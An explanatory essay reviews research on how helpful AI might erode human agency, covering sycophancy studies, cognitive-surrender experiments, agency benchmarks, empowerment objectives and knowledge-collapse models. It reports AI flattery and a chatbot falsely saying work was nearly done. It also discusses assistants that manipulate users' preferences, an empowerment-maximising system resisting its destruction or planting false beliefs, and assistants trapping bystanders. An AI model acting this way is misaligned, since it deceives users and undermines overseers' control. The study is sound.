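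The other explanation is that people want to defer. Someone who has agonised over a message for a week may be glad to hand it over, and still be glad a year later. If so, the ratings are accurate and it is a mistake to call the conversation disempowering. Sharma and colleagues accept that their findings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

Under both explanations, users approve of the advice at the time. The difference is in what they will think later, once they know what the advice led to, and researchers can't learn that from a thumbs up. For beliefs, the idea that ratings mislead is much more plausible, because hardly anyone wants to be wrong about whether the neighbours are spying on them. For values and actions, the answer probably varies from person to person, and researchers would have to interview users months later to find out.

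Training a model on human preferences does not necessarily teach it to take over users' judgement. Sharma and colleagues invented 360 conversations designed to elicit this behaviour and had Claude write 32 replies to each. They then used a preference model, which predicts the reply people would like best, to choose among them. The chosen replies were about as likely to be disempowering as the others, so the preference model neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowerment. The result is rough because the model that graded the replies for disempowerment sometimes graded identical advice differently when Claude added a phrase such as "but you know best".

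### Cognitive surrender

People may also hand over their judgement without deciding to. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) distinguishes cognitive offloading from cognitive surrender, in which a person stops thinking and adopts the AI's answer without checking it.

Researchers tested 1,372 people on puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Most participants could consult GPT-4o as they worked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

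In the first experiment, people without AI solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with AI solved 71 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. Those who asked it a question and got a wrong answer followed that answer about 80 per cent of the time. Access to the AI raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, though about half its answers were wrong.

The figure of 80 per cent overstates how far people surrendered their judgement to the AI. The AI's wrong answers were ones that people are prone to give anyway, and more than half of the answers people gave alone were wrong. Many who followed the AI would therefore have made the same mistake without it. The fall in correct answers from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is better evidence of surrender, because it reflects questions people would otherwise have got right.

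In another experiment, some people earned 20 cents for each correct answer and learnt at once whether they had been right. They rejected 42 per cent of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for people without the payment and feedback. So people can check an AI when they have a reason to and can see the results. They seldom get such feedback on personal decisions. Tom will not find out by the evening whether he was right about his partner, and nobody will ever tell Helen whether she is right about what she owes her mother.

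If the AI is always right, people who surrender to it will solve more puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better reasoner can be best, but they worry that people may not know when or why they have deferred. Helen could then mistake the system's opinion for her own conclusion and see no need to reconsider it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect that occurred even when the advice was wrong and people had been promised money for accuracy.

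People may resist an AI's moral advice more than its answers to puzzles. *Tailored to you* (2026) mentions an experiment in which people seldom adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with bad reasons. They were apparently reading the reasons, which would be surprising if they had surrendered their judgement to the AI.

### People who feel more capable

Many regular users feel that AI has given them more control over their lives. For *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. The researchers, several of them at Google, collected diaries, interviewed participants and visited them at home and at work. A parent in Singapore who had known nothing about services for autistic children now felt able to judge whether a clinician was any good.

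These gains mattered more to users than the AI's mistakes. Rhonda, an American business owner, asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because she believed it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult.

If the chatbot did help Rhonda escape, it greatly increased her agency, and her approval was a good guide to her interests. But Beacock and colleagues warn that people can feel more capable without becoming so. They also recruited people who used AI daily, so they would have missed anyone who had tried it and given up. Even some of these daily users were worried. Travis, who valued the help with data analysis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and feared that he was "getting dumb".

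People with unstable lives felt they had gained the most. Angela, who described her chatbot as her adviser and nutritionist, was juggling several jobs, had lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. In the Claude conversations, distortion was more common when users were vulnerable or dependent. So the people with the most to gain from this kind of help may also face the greatest risk from it.

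### Testing the assistants

Researchers can also test how assistants respond when people try to hand over a decision. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six kinds of behaviour that they believe support agency. One AI model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users for each kind, and another marked the replies, starting from ten points and deducting some for each fault.

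| Behaviour | Average score |
|---|---|
| Not manipulating the user's values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Keeping social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

The newest models in the test were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. In the tests of important decisions, the user asked the model to make a choice, such as whether to quit a job, and promised to act on the answer. Anthropic's models averaged 60 per cent, and those from Elon Musk's company xAI averaged 18 per cent. Across all the models, the typical reply expressed hesitation but still made a recommendation.

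In the tests of values, the user cared more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money. Anthropic's models, which were the best at leaving decisions to people, scored lowest on these tests, at 25 per cent. They often steered users back towards the conventional choice.

Sturgeon and colleagues point out that xAI's models did well where supporting agency mostly meant following instructions, and worst where it meant resisting them. An intent-aligned assistant would have a similar problem, because it would decide for a user who sincerely wanted it to, and score lower as a result. The researchers assume that no current assistant should make such a choice after one short message. That is reasonable for a chatbot that knows nothing about the user's savings, but less so for a system that has done Helen's tax returns for years. People also disagree about what counts as good behaviour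 here. When 468 people rated a sample of the replies, their ratings agreed only weakly.

These tests also looked only at a model's first reply. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) follows whole conversations and reports that models sometimes support users' own thinking at first, but decide for them when users press for a definite answer.

### What a well-intentioned system would avoid

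Helen's truthful system would not tell Tom that his partner was manipulating him if it had heard only his side. It would therefore avoid flattery, which was the most common danger to users' beliefs in the Claude conversations.

Real systems have improved in this respect. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships. It gave way more often when users argued with it. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship problems and tested them by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. On relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people half as often as Opus 4.6. The model had also changed in other ways, so Anthropic does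 not claim that this training caused the improvement.

Correcting flattery can go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor, but slightly more often a "wet blanket", meaning needlessly discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A system that talks someone out of a good plan steers them just as much as one that praises a bad plan.

The danger to values and actions would remain. Anthropic calls reducing sycophancy "necessary but not sufficient", because users also hand over their judgement by choice. To protect Helen's judgement, her system would have to consider how she reaches her view as well as whether it is sensible.

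The system could start by asking Helen what she wants her brother to understand. In tests by Sturgeon and colleagues, most older models hardly ever asked such questions, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored more than 60 per cent for asking them. If Helen thinks about the question and answers it, the message can express her own view even if she writes none of it. But at the end of a long day she may want only the draft, and a system that follows her intentions will supply it.

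Helen may lose something even if the draft is excellent, because people often find out what they think by struggling to put it into words. None of these studies followed people for long enough to show whether those who stop doing this come to know their own minds less well. How much people lose also depends on what they would have done without the AI. Anthropic found that only 22 per cent of the people who asked for guidance mentioned looking for support elsewhere, and some had come to Claude because they could not afford a professional. Without her system, Helen might have thought harder about her brother, or put off writing to him for another month.

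## How an AI that follows our intentions can still reduce our options

Anyone who thinks good help can do hidden harm has to explain why a capable, well-meaning AI might not foresee that harm and act on it. A system that can write Helen's message to her brother can presumably also predict how years of such help will affect her. It can detect that she has stopped reading contracts, and it has information about what happened to the chess players, so it should be able to predict that she will regret the effects and do something about them.

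If the system warns Helen and she decides that free evenings are worth more to her than close reading, she has made a choice and there is nothing to fix. The puzzle is about losses she would have refused if she had seen them coming.

### What a request leaves out

Helen's intentions are mostly about the task in front of her. On Tuesday she wants a contract back by five o'clock. Handing over one contract makes no noticeable difference to her skill, so each request is reasonable. But her skill declines over several hundred such requests, and a system that considers them one at a time will grant them all. The system may be able to predict this decline, but nobody has asked it to count the decline against granting a request, so the prediction doesn't affect what it does.

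One reply is that this interprets Helen's intentions too narrowly, and that the system should serve what she would want if she knew everything relevant. A commenter on *Agency engineering*, an early forum post by Mitelut, made a similar point. The commenter distinguished "truly aligned" AI, which protects people from the distorting influence of powerful technology, from almost aligned AI, which seems safe only at first. Mitelut replied that people's intentions come largely from the society around them. Since nobody understands how this happens, engineers cannot specify which influences to keep out.

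The commenter is right that a perfect system would avoid the problem, but mainly because of how the comment defines "truly aligned". Engineers would still have to find out what Helen would want if she were fully informed, which may depend on who informs her.

### When advice changes what people want

Intentions are also a poor guide if the system's own advice changes them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. Whichever instruction the assistant follows, it goes against something Alice intended.

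Now suppose engineers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It may learn that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly without guilt, and she really is satisfied. This outcome might have horrified her earlier self, whom nobody can now consult.

Carroll and colleagues formalize this by changing the standard model of decision-making, in which a single function R scores every action. In their version, the score R_θ depends on the person's state of mind, θ, which the AI can alter. For example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and gives the first one he sees a score of −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who gives each later one a score of 100. The total over three rounds is 100, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him if it is planning for at least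 three rounds.

Judging everything by Bob's original views would prevent this. But if Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI following that rule would keep feeding him conspiracy theories indefinitely. A therapy chatbot that followed it might encourage a patient's unhealthy thoughts because the patient approved of them when treatment began. Having the AI plan less far ahead is only a partial remedy, since short-sighted systems can have other incentives to influence people.

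Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for. Each one either rewarded influence that people might well object to or was so cautious that the AI could do nothing in many situations. They also point out that good and bad influence can look the same mathematically. If Bob's scores described a man who hated vegetables and came to love them, most people would approve of the change.

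These results apply most directly to systems that plan ahead to raise a person's scores. Helen's system may never plan to change her mind, but its advice can still change her, as a good friend's advice does. Carroll and colleagues find the example of friendship somewhat reassuring, because people usually manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

### The argument for protecting agency separately

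A broader argument comes from Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, in *Position* (2024), the conference version of their 2023 preprint. It runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: An intent-aligned system does what people intend, or what they would judge to be good.

Premise 2: Such systems change what people intend, through their advice and through their effects on society.

Premise 3: People have no dependable biological or psychological defence against this.

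The fourth premise is that a system with many aims gives up the ones that are hard to satisfy in favour of easier ones, unless somebody protects the harder ones separately.

Premise 5: Human control is one of the hard ones, because complicated problems are often easier to solve without it.

Conclusion: Systems that follow only human intentions will reduce human agency, even if they are truthful and seek no power for themselves.

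Premise 2 is hard to deny, but Premise 3 is more doubtful. Even if people can't feel that something has shaped their wishes, they can still look for signs of it by comparing their experiences with friends, rereading old letters or going without the system for a month.

Another objection is that people value their own agency, so a system that learned their values properly would protect it. Mitelut answers that human values are flexible, and people can come to care less about agency. This is a reason to protect agency separately only if AI tends to make people care less about it. Helen's system might as easily make her care more, for instance by recommending books about independence.

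Mitelut and colleagues support premises 4 and 5 with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They expect the loss of human control to become the best solution to the increasingly complex problems that AI systems face. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect that a system that maximises people's satisfaction will satisfy them in ways that miss what they care about. But it doesn't imply that agency in particular will suffer. That depends on whether human control hinders the system, and sometimes it helps. Helen's system, for example, will plan her mother's care much better if she keeps correcting it.

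The 2023 preprint says agency "needs to be separated" from a system's other aims, while the conference paper says only that it "may need to be". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

### Agency as a sum

Mitelut and colleagues also propose a way to measure agency. They treat a person's agency at time t as the sum

Fₜ = f(g₁, t) + f(g₂, t) + … + f(gₖ, t),

where g₁ to gₖ are the goals open to the person and f is how much each adds to that person's agency. An action can raise some of these values and lower others. To discourage losses, they multiply the new value of any goal that has fallen by a penalty factor, ζ.

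Suppose Helen has two goals, running a busy practice and being able to read a contract herself, and each is worth 5. After a few years with her AI system, the first is worth 9 and the second 2, so the plain sum has risen from 10 to 11. Multiplying the second value by a penalty factor of 0.3 gives a new total of 9 + (0.3 × 2) = 9.6, so a system that used the penalty would count the change as a loss of agency rather than a gain.

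In the full proposal, the system adds up the penalised agency of everyone its action affects and weighs this total together with the action's ordinary reward. Mitelut and colleagues want it to calculate the two separately, so that it cannot reduce agency unnoticed while improving something else.

### Four options and a very small nudge

Mitelut and colleagues ran simulations to show how agency could decline. A simulated person repeatedly chooses among four options and learns from the results. Some options pay off more often than others, but all give the same reward in the long run. The options' values also drift at random. At each step, an AI works out which option is best, suggests it and raises its value. This increase is 1/200 the size of the random changes. Over 10,000 steps, one option crowded out the other three. The person also collected much more reward than they did without the AI.

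Helen's dinners could go the same way. Suppose her tastes vary from week to week, but over a year she likes curry, fish, pasta and soup equally. Her system suggests whichever she currently likes best, and each suggestion makes her like that dish slightly more. Eventually she eats curry every night and enjoys her dinners more than ever.

Such a small nudge can matter because random changes largely cancel out, while nudges in the same direction add up. After n random steps of size s, a value is typically about s√n from where it started. A steady nudge of s/200 per step moves it by ns/200. After 10,000 steps, the random distance is about 100 × s and the nudge has added 50 × s. After 40,000 steps, the two are equal. In the simulation, one option took over sooner than this, probably because the AI kept favouring whichever option was already ahead.

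The result depends above all on the AI's advice changing what Helen likes. If it didn't, she would follow the suggestions from curry to fish to soup as her tastes changed, getting the benefit of good advice while still eating all four dishes. The result also depends on nothing counteracting the AI's influence. Boredom would do so, since most people who eat curry every night for a fortnight want something else. The AI could also alternate among options that are nearly as good as the favourite, which would spread its influence more evenly.

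Keeping the AI to the person's original values does not seem to solve the problem. When Mitelut and colleagues fixed the AI's information at the start, the results were similar. A system that has data only on what Helen liked in January will still recommend it in June, and her tastes will follow the recommendations. This resembles Carroll's example of Bob, whose original views become permanent.

A hard limit on the AI's total influence would help. Making each nudge smaller only postpones the effect, because a nudge half as big needs four times as many steps to match the random changes. But if the AI could never move any option's value by more than, say, 5s in all, random changes of about 100s would soon outweigh its influence, and Helen's favourite dish would keep changing much as it did before. Such a limit would be hard to enforce, because the system would have to know how much of the change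 in Helen's tastes was due to its suggestions and how much to her friends, her age or the weather. A strict limit would also rule out welcome influence, such as that of a good teacher.

It is also unclear whether the simulated person has lost any agency. The nudges raise the value of one option without lowering the others, and Helen can still cook fish if she wants to. So the penalty never applies to the nudges unless f counts a goal as less valuable when a person stops thinking about it. The outcome is more serious if unused options disappear, as skills do without practice. The simulation shows how people's choices could narrow while they grow more satisfied, but it doesn't show that they could no longer choose otherwise.

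### Problems with the penalty

The penalty is flawed because it multiplies what is left of a goal rather than what was lost. If Helen's two goals went from 5 and 5 to 11 and 0, the second would add nothing with or without a penalty. The total would rise from 10 to 11, and the system would approve. So the system can reject an action that damages her reading but accept one that destroys it. The penalty is also very large for small losses. A goal that slips from 5 to 4.9 counts as only 1.47, so a system might refuse an excellent plan because of a trivial drawback.

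Subtracting a multiple of the loss itself would fix this. If the system subtracted twice the loss, the change to 9 and 2 would give 11 − 6 = 5, and the change to 11 and 0 would give 11 − 10 = 1. Destroying a goal would then be worse than damaging it, and a slight loss would lower the result only a little.

But a finite penalty can't support the claim that no gain outweighs lost agency. With the original factor of 0.3, the total returns to 10 if Helen's practice becomes worth 9.4 instead of 9, and anything above that counts as an improvement. The action's ordinary reward can also make up for the loss. Mitelut and colleagues call agency a "non-competing objective", but agency and reward do compete if a system adds them together, and ζ only helps set the rate at which one can be traded for the other. A finite penalty therefore suits people who think agency matters a great deal, but not more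 than everything else.

Mitelut and colleagues also allow a penalty of minus infinity, so that no loss of options is acceptable. This would forbid much ordinary help. If the system helps Helen rent an office for five years, she gives up some freedom to move. If it helps her win a client, another solicitor loses one, and the full formula includes that solicitor's agency too. Even doing nothing would break the rule, because people lose options as they grow older. Every possible action would therefore score minus infinity, so the rule gives no basis for choosing between them.

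A more workable rule would compare each action with what would happen without the system and apply a strict penalty to only a few goals. The formula allows this because each goal can have its own factor. Helen might allow no exceptions to her ability to leave the service, get her records back and reconsider her decisions, but accept trade-offs about everything else.

Someone would still have to choose these goals and decide how much each matters. If Helen does it, her judgements may already reflect years of the system's advice, which is the problem the penalty was supposed to solve. The 2023 preprint proposes that AI systems, rather than humans, should increasingly make these evaluations. But then if Helen told her system that she no longer cares about reading contracts, it could overrule her for her own good. Mitelut and colleagues define agency partly as freedom from domination by others,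 and a system that decides which of her goals matter would come close to dominating her.

The forum post instead suggested deciding which rights people value and then to "hard-code them". One commenter warned that people who study AI safety tend to lose faith in hard-coding complicated rules and become more interested in having systems learn them correctly. Mitelut agreed that hard-coding was probably not the best solution. A short list of rights, such as the right to leave, seems more promising than a complete list of everybody's goals, though it would do little to preserve Helen's skill.

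### Maximising human power

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a forum post by Jacob Cannell, makes the bolder proposal that an AI's main aim should be to maximise human empowerment. People who want very different things in the long run can mostly use the same means, such as health, money and knowledge. A system that gave Helen more of these would help her with nearly any plan, without needing to know what it was.

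Critics on the forum objected that people also want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, not just to gain power. A system designed only to maximize empowerment would never let Helen spend £100 on a nice dinner if she could invest it. Cannell accepted this and said it was why the title contained the word "almost", since empowerment covers only the long-term part of what people want. A harder case is a dying patient who refuses further treatment. The patient gives up every remaining option, so such a system would have a reason to resist the refusal.

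Another objection was that people make mistakes, and more power lets them make bigger ones. A supporter replied that an addictive drug reduces a person's power in the long run, so a system that looked far enough ahead would not supply it. But to reason this way, the system needs a theory of when people act irrationally, and someone who disagrees with that theory may end up with fewer choices.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a practical version, a coding assistant trained to increase the programmer's influence over what happens next. It does not need to know what the programmer intends, so it does not interrupt with questions. Programmers preferred it to another assistant, which is encouraging. But people's preferences are weak evidence that they have kept their power, as the approval ratings for Claude suggested.

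Giving one person more power can take power from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant, its user and a bystander on a small grid with walls and boxes. They measured empowerment by how much a person's actions over the next three steps affected where things ended up. The bystander counted as disempowered if their empowerment was lower than it would have been with an assistant that acted at random. Some assistants were designed to empower the user, and others to infer the user's goal and help with it.

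| What the assistant could do | Bystander disempowered: empowering the user | Bystander disempowered: inferring the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Although none of the assistants was designed to cause harm, some blocked the bystander's way or trapped the bystander in a corner because they had not been instructed to take the bystander into account. The assistants that inferred goals may have frozen the bystander so often because they treated the bystander's movements as interference. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. An assistant that could move any box, for example, had more ways to help its user without getting in anyone's way.

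The problem is a familiar one. If Helen's system always books the last meeting room, her colleagues lose out even though the system has no information about them. But a tiny grid is a poor guide to how often this would happen in a real office, and a random assistant is a strange standard of comparison. In a further test, Yang and colleagues had the assistant maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out before, this improved the bystander's position in about half and made no clear difference in the rest, but the user earned significantly less reward.

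Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build this concern for other people into the system's aim. They start with C, a person's chance of attaining a goal, which counts for less the longer the goal takes. The person's power is then

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₖ²),

summed over all the goals that the person might have, whether or not the person actually has them. For example, someone who could certainly attain any one of eight goals would have three bits of power.

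When the system adds up power across people, each further bit counts for less, and there is a limit to how much any one person's power can count. Because of this limit, the system can treat some losses as impossible to make up for without giving them an infinite penalty. At one setting, no gain to seven people who start with one bit each can make up for taking away an eighth person's only bit.

But the same measure would not protect Helen against the narrowing in the earlier example. If her chances of attaining two goals go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.2, the sum of the squares rises from 0.5 to 0.85, so her measured power rises too. Heitzig and Potham chose squares because they think a person has more power with a few reliable options than with many that may fail. That view is sensible, but the penalty of Mitelut and colleagues would count the same change as a loss.

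Their measure gives every possible goal the same weight. This seems to avoid the question of who values the goals, but someone must still decide what counts as a separate goal. If each brand of breakfast cereal counts as one, a well-stocked supermarket could increase Helen's power more than being able to visit her mother would. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals that a person probably has, which would make the system more useful but also bring back the danger that its advice changes the goals it serves.

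Some of the behaviour they derive would suit Helen. The system would offer her a manageable number of options rather than as many as possible, because people choose badly from very long menus. It would sometimes ask her to confirm an order before doing something irreversible. In one example, it asks once if she gives the wrong order one time in ten. It would usually let her pause it, but it would probably try to stop her destroying it, since she would then lose its help for good. It might also give people false beliefs about one another to help them cooperate, which Helen's truthful system would not do.

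The measure also counts what Helen can achieve with the system's help, so she can score very highly while losing the ability to manage alone. Heitzig and Potham expect that such a system would teach people useful skills, but they have not shown this. To reduce dependence, they suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even acting to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to keep Helen able to cope without it. The amount of practice it gave her would depend on the chance of failure it assumed, and the more reliable the system really was, the more its designers would have to exaggerate that chance.

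## Effects on shared knowledge and collective control

Even a system that kept Helen's skills and options intact could not protect her from the effects of other people's choices. She relies on colleagues who write about new kinds of clause, on solicitors who can still work without AI, and on a government that needs her taxes. All of these may weaken if millions of people sensibly accept good help. Economists use the term "externality" for an effect on others that a decision-maker has no reason to count. For example, a driver who joins a busy road considers her own delay but not the delay she causes everyone behind her.

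Researchers have proposed three ways helpful AI could weaken shared knowledge and collective control. People may stop adding to the knowledge they share, they may find AI too hard to give up once they have lost their skills, or they may lose influence over companies and governments that no longer need their work.

### The common stock of knowledge

Suppose a client sends Helen, a solicitor, an unusual clause about who owns the data a machine produces. To advise him, she reads cases, compares contracts and calls a colleague. As well as finding out what this client needs, she learns something about the law in general, and some of this reaches other solicitors through conversations, articles and the contracts she drafts. Nobody pays for this contribution to shared knowledge, because the client is paying only for the advice.

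Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, build a mathematical model around this by-product. In the model, each person needs both general knowledge and knowledge of their own case. Knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge, just as a doctor who notices every symptom can't treat a patient without understanding the disease. People gain both kinds by learning, but the AI supplies only knowledge of the case.

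The stock of general knowledge, X, measures how precisely people understand a changing world. In simplified notation, it follows the rule

Xₜ₊₁ = 1 / [1/(Xₜ + L) + D],

where L is what everyone's learning adds in a period and D is how far the world then moves on, which makes old knowledge out of date. If D is 0.05, for example, a stock of 4 stays at 4 as long as learning adds 1 in each period. If people learn only half as much, the stock gradually falls to about 2.9.

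In the model, general knowledge makes learning about a particular case worthwhile. A solicitor who understands the law gets much more from an hour with a client's papers than one who barely understands it. Accurate AI advice leads people to learn less, and at first they are better off. But their successors inherit less general knowledge, so they have less reason to learn and pass on even less.

Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to incentives. Acemoglu and colleagues show that total collapse can be a stable outcome only if a 1 per cent fall in the reward for learning makes people cut their effort by more than 4 per cent. When the stock of shared knowledge is very small, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. If people cut their effort by 2 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in the reward, halving the stock only halves their effort,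 which is more than enough for the stock to recover. If they cut it by 6 per cent, their effort falls to an eighth, and the stock dwindles to nothing.

When people respond this strongly and AI is moderately accurate, a community that starts with enough knowledge keeps much of it, while one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. The tipping point rises as AI becomes more accurate, and beyond a certain accuracy every community loses all its knowledge. When people respond less strongly, knowledge still declines as AI improves, but without a sudden collapse.

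Under a mild technical condition, long-run welfare rises with AI accuracy up to a point, then falls. Advice that is already nearly right can't improve much, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm because less remains. As the advice approaches perfection, people end up no better off than if they had no information at all.

This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that advice is useless to someone without general knowledge. But a patient who takes the right tablets gets better without understanding the disease. Helen's system also has information about contract law as well as about her clients. Acemoglu and colleagues leave such general information out of their main model because they assume that books, the internet and older tools already share it well. The model fits best where people must still combine the AI's advice with their own understanding.

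### A limit on accuracy

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could protect learning by "garbling" AI advice, which means adding random errors to it. If knowledge has run low, the regulator first blocks the advice completely so that people have to learn for themselves. Once knowledge has recovered, it allows the advice again but caps its accuracy at the level that makes people best off in the long run. In the model, no other policy that eventually settles on a fixed limit does better.

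This result is based on average welfare over an endless future, so a temporary ban does not count against a policy, however long it lasts, even though people would have to manage without good medical advice during the ban. The best accuracy may also be close to the accuracy that causes collapse. In the version of the model with a cliff, when a very large community shares its knowledge, the best accuracy is more than 80 per cent of the level that causes collapse. A regulator who set the cap a little too high could therefore cause a collapse.

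*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls this remedy politically infeasible, which seems right. Few voters would support making medical software wrong on purpose, and many would look for an accurate version abroad. Helping people share what they learn would be more popular, and in the model it always raises welfare. But its returns diminish sharply. The AI accuracy a community can withstand grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share, so each equal increase in accuracy requires multiplying that number by the same factor.

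### Grandmothers and machines that discover things

The people in this model are all alike, live for one period, and learn only for their own benefit before the next cohort replaces them. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities include older experts who teach and correct others because they care what the next generation will know, and that AI does not remove this motive. Robbins compares these experts to grandmothers, who helped children survive throughout human evolution. Even in hunter-gatherer societies, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive.

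Even a few such people would make a large difference. In the example above, if everyone else stopped learning but a small group kept adding a tenth of the original amount, the stock would settle at about a third of its old level instead of vanishing. If the group added only a hundredth, the stock would settle at about a ninth.

However, today's experts learnt their trade when beginners still did the work. If Helen's son and his contemporaries never learn to read a contract, nobody may be able to replace her when she retires, so overlapping generations might only postpone the loss. Robbins partly addresses this by proposing posts in law, medicine, engineering and education for senior people to check what AI produces and use its mistakes to improve standards. Those posts would preserve knowledge for longer if their holders also had to train successors.

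*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* also criticises the assumption that AI cannot produce general knowledge. That assumption is already false in some fields where a machine can test its own ideas, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention Go, the search for faster algorithms and computer-checked proofs. In an extension of their model that includes such discoveries, knowledge never falls to zero. More accurate personal advice still lowers it, but if the discoveries come fast enough, people could have more general knowledge than before, even though they contribute less themselves.

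There is little direct evidence for the model. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the site's decline to people asking AI instead, and report a similar pattern on Wikipedia for topics that ChatGPT covers well. This supports the claim that people contribute less when they have AI. But a fall in posts does not necessarily mean a loss of knowledge, since many questions on the site have been answered before. Nobody has measured how much less people learn when learning is less rewarding, so we don't know whether any real profession is near a tipping point.

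### Two stable ways of working

Skills can be hard to recover even when knowledge survives in books. This can produce lock-in, which is dependence that continues after the original reasons for it have gone. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a large group of people who do the same job with or without AI. Without AI, the value of a person's work equals their skill, which ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (expert). With AI, everyone's work has the same value, b. Skill grows with practice and fades with reliance on AI. Occasionally, each person looks at a randomly chosen colleague and tends to copy them if they are doing better.

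Suppose b is 0.6. In a group of experts, anyone who tries AI produces worse work than the others, so the habit doesn't spread. If everyone already relies on AI and has lost their skill, someone who gives it up starts near 0, well below the 0.6 that colleagues get. At the learning rate Lambiotte uses, catching up takes between four and five weeks of practice if people reconsider their habits about once a week. Most go back to AI before then. Both ways of working are therefore stable, although everyone would do better as an expert.

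| Benefit of AI (b) | A group of experts | A group that has lost its skill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | Keeps working without AI | Returns to working without AI |
| Between 0.32 and 1 | Keeps working without AI | Keeps relying on AI |
| Above 1 | Adopts AI | Keeps relying on AI |

If skills never faded, people would adopt AI whenever b rose above 1 and drop it whenever b fell below 1. When skills fade, experts still adopt AI once b rises above 1, but people who already use it don't give it up until b falls below 0.32.

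A temporary rise in the benefit of AI can therefore cause lasting dependence. In one set of simulations, a few people also changed their habits at random. Lambiotte raised the benefit of AI from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6. None of the 20 simulated groups stayed dependent when the increase lasted 15 weeks, but all of them did when it lasted 17.

This gives a supplier considerable power, even if its AI system never deceives or disobeys a user. In the basic model, a company could attract experts with an excellent, cheap service and then raise its price until the benefit was only just above 0.32, without losing them. Competition would limit the price rises, but it would not restore anyone's skill.

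Lambiotte's results also suggest that good retraining would make dependence easier to reverse. If people relearnt skills twice as fast, they would return to working without AI once the benefit fell below 0.49. If skills faded at a quarter of the speed, people would still return at the same point, but the temporary boost would have to last about 37 weeks instead of 16 to leave them dependent on AI. A skilled person who still works without AI has about three times as much influence on the outcome as an equally skilled AI user, because colleagues can see that working without AI is worthwhile.

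### How far to trust the lock-in models

Other models also produce lock-in, but its strength varies. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) first give everyone the group's average skill. Adoption then jumps when the benefit of AI reaches 0.925 and reverses only when the benefit falls to 0.325. When they track each person's skill separately, in a case where skills change about as fast as habits, the range of benefit in which adoption depends on its history shrinks to between 0.79 and 0.96. Lock-in is weaker because people who avoid AI stay skilled and so remain worth copying, but the group may split into experts and people who can't manage without AI.

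Frigerio and colleagues also consider the possibility that AI makes everyone's work more alike. Where originality matters, this makes the work less valuable, which discourages people from using AI. An AI system with more varied output would be more useful to each user, but it would also remove this discouragement and so make widespread dependence harder to reverse.

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) reaches the most alarming conclusion, with a model in which human ability collapses when AI reaches roughly 85 per cent of expert performance. In the model, people need some existing ability to learn, so those who have lost nearly all of it recover extremely slowly. By the paper's own measure, GPT-4 passed the 85 per cent threshold in March 2023. But the data behind this threshold are weak. Park and colleagues base one of their forgetting rates on the fall in the Polish doctors'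 detection rate, which may not reflect lost skill. They also treat the failure of 38 per cent of pilots on a task as a 38 per cent loss of ability.

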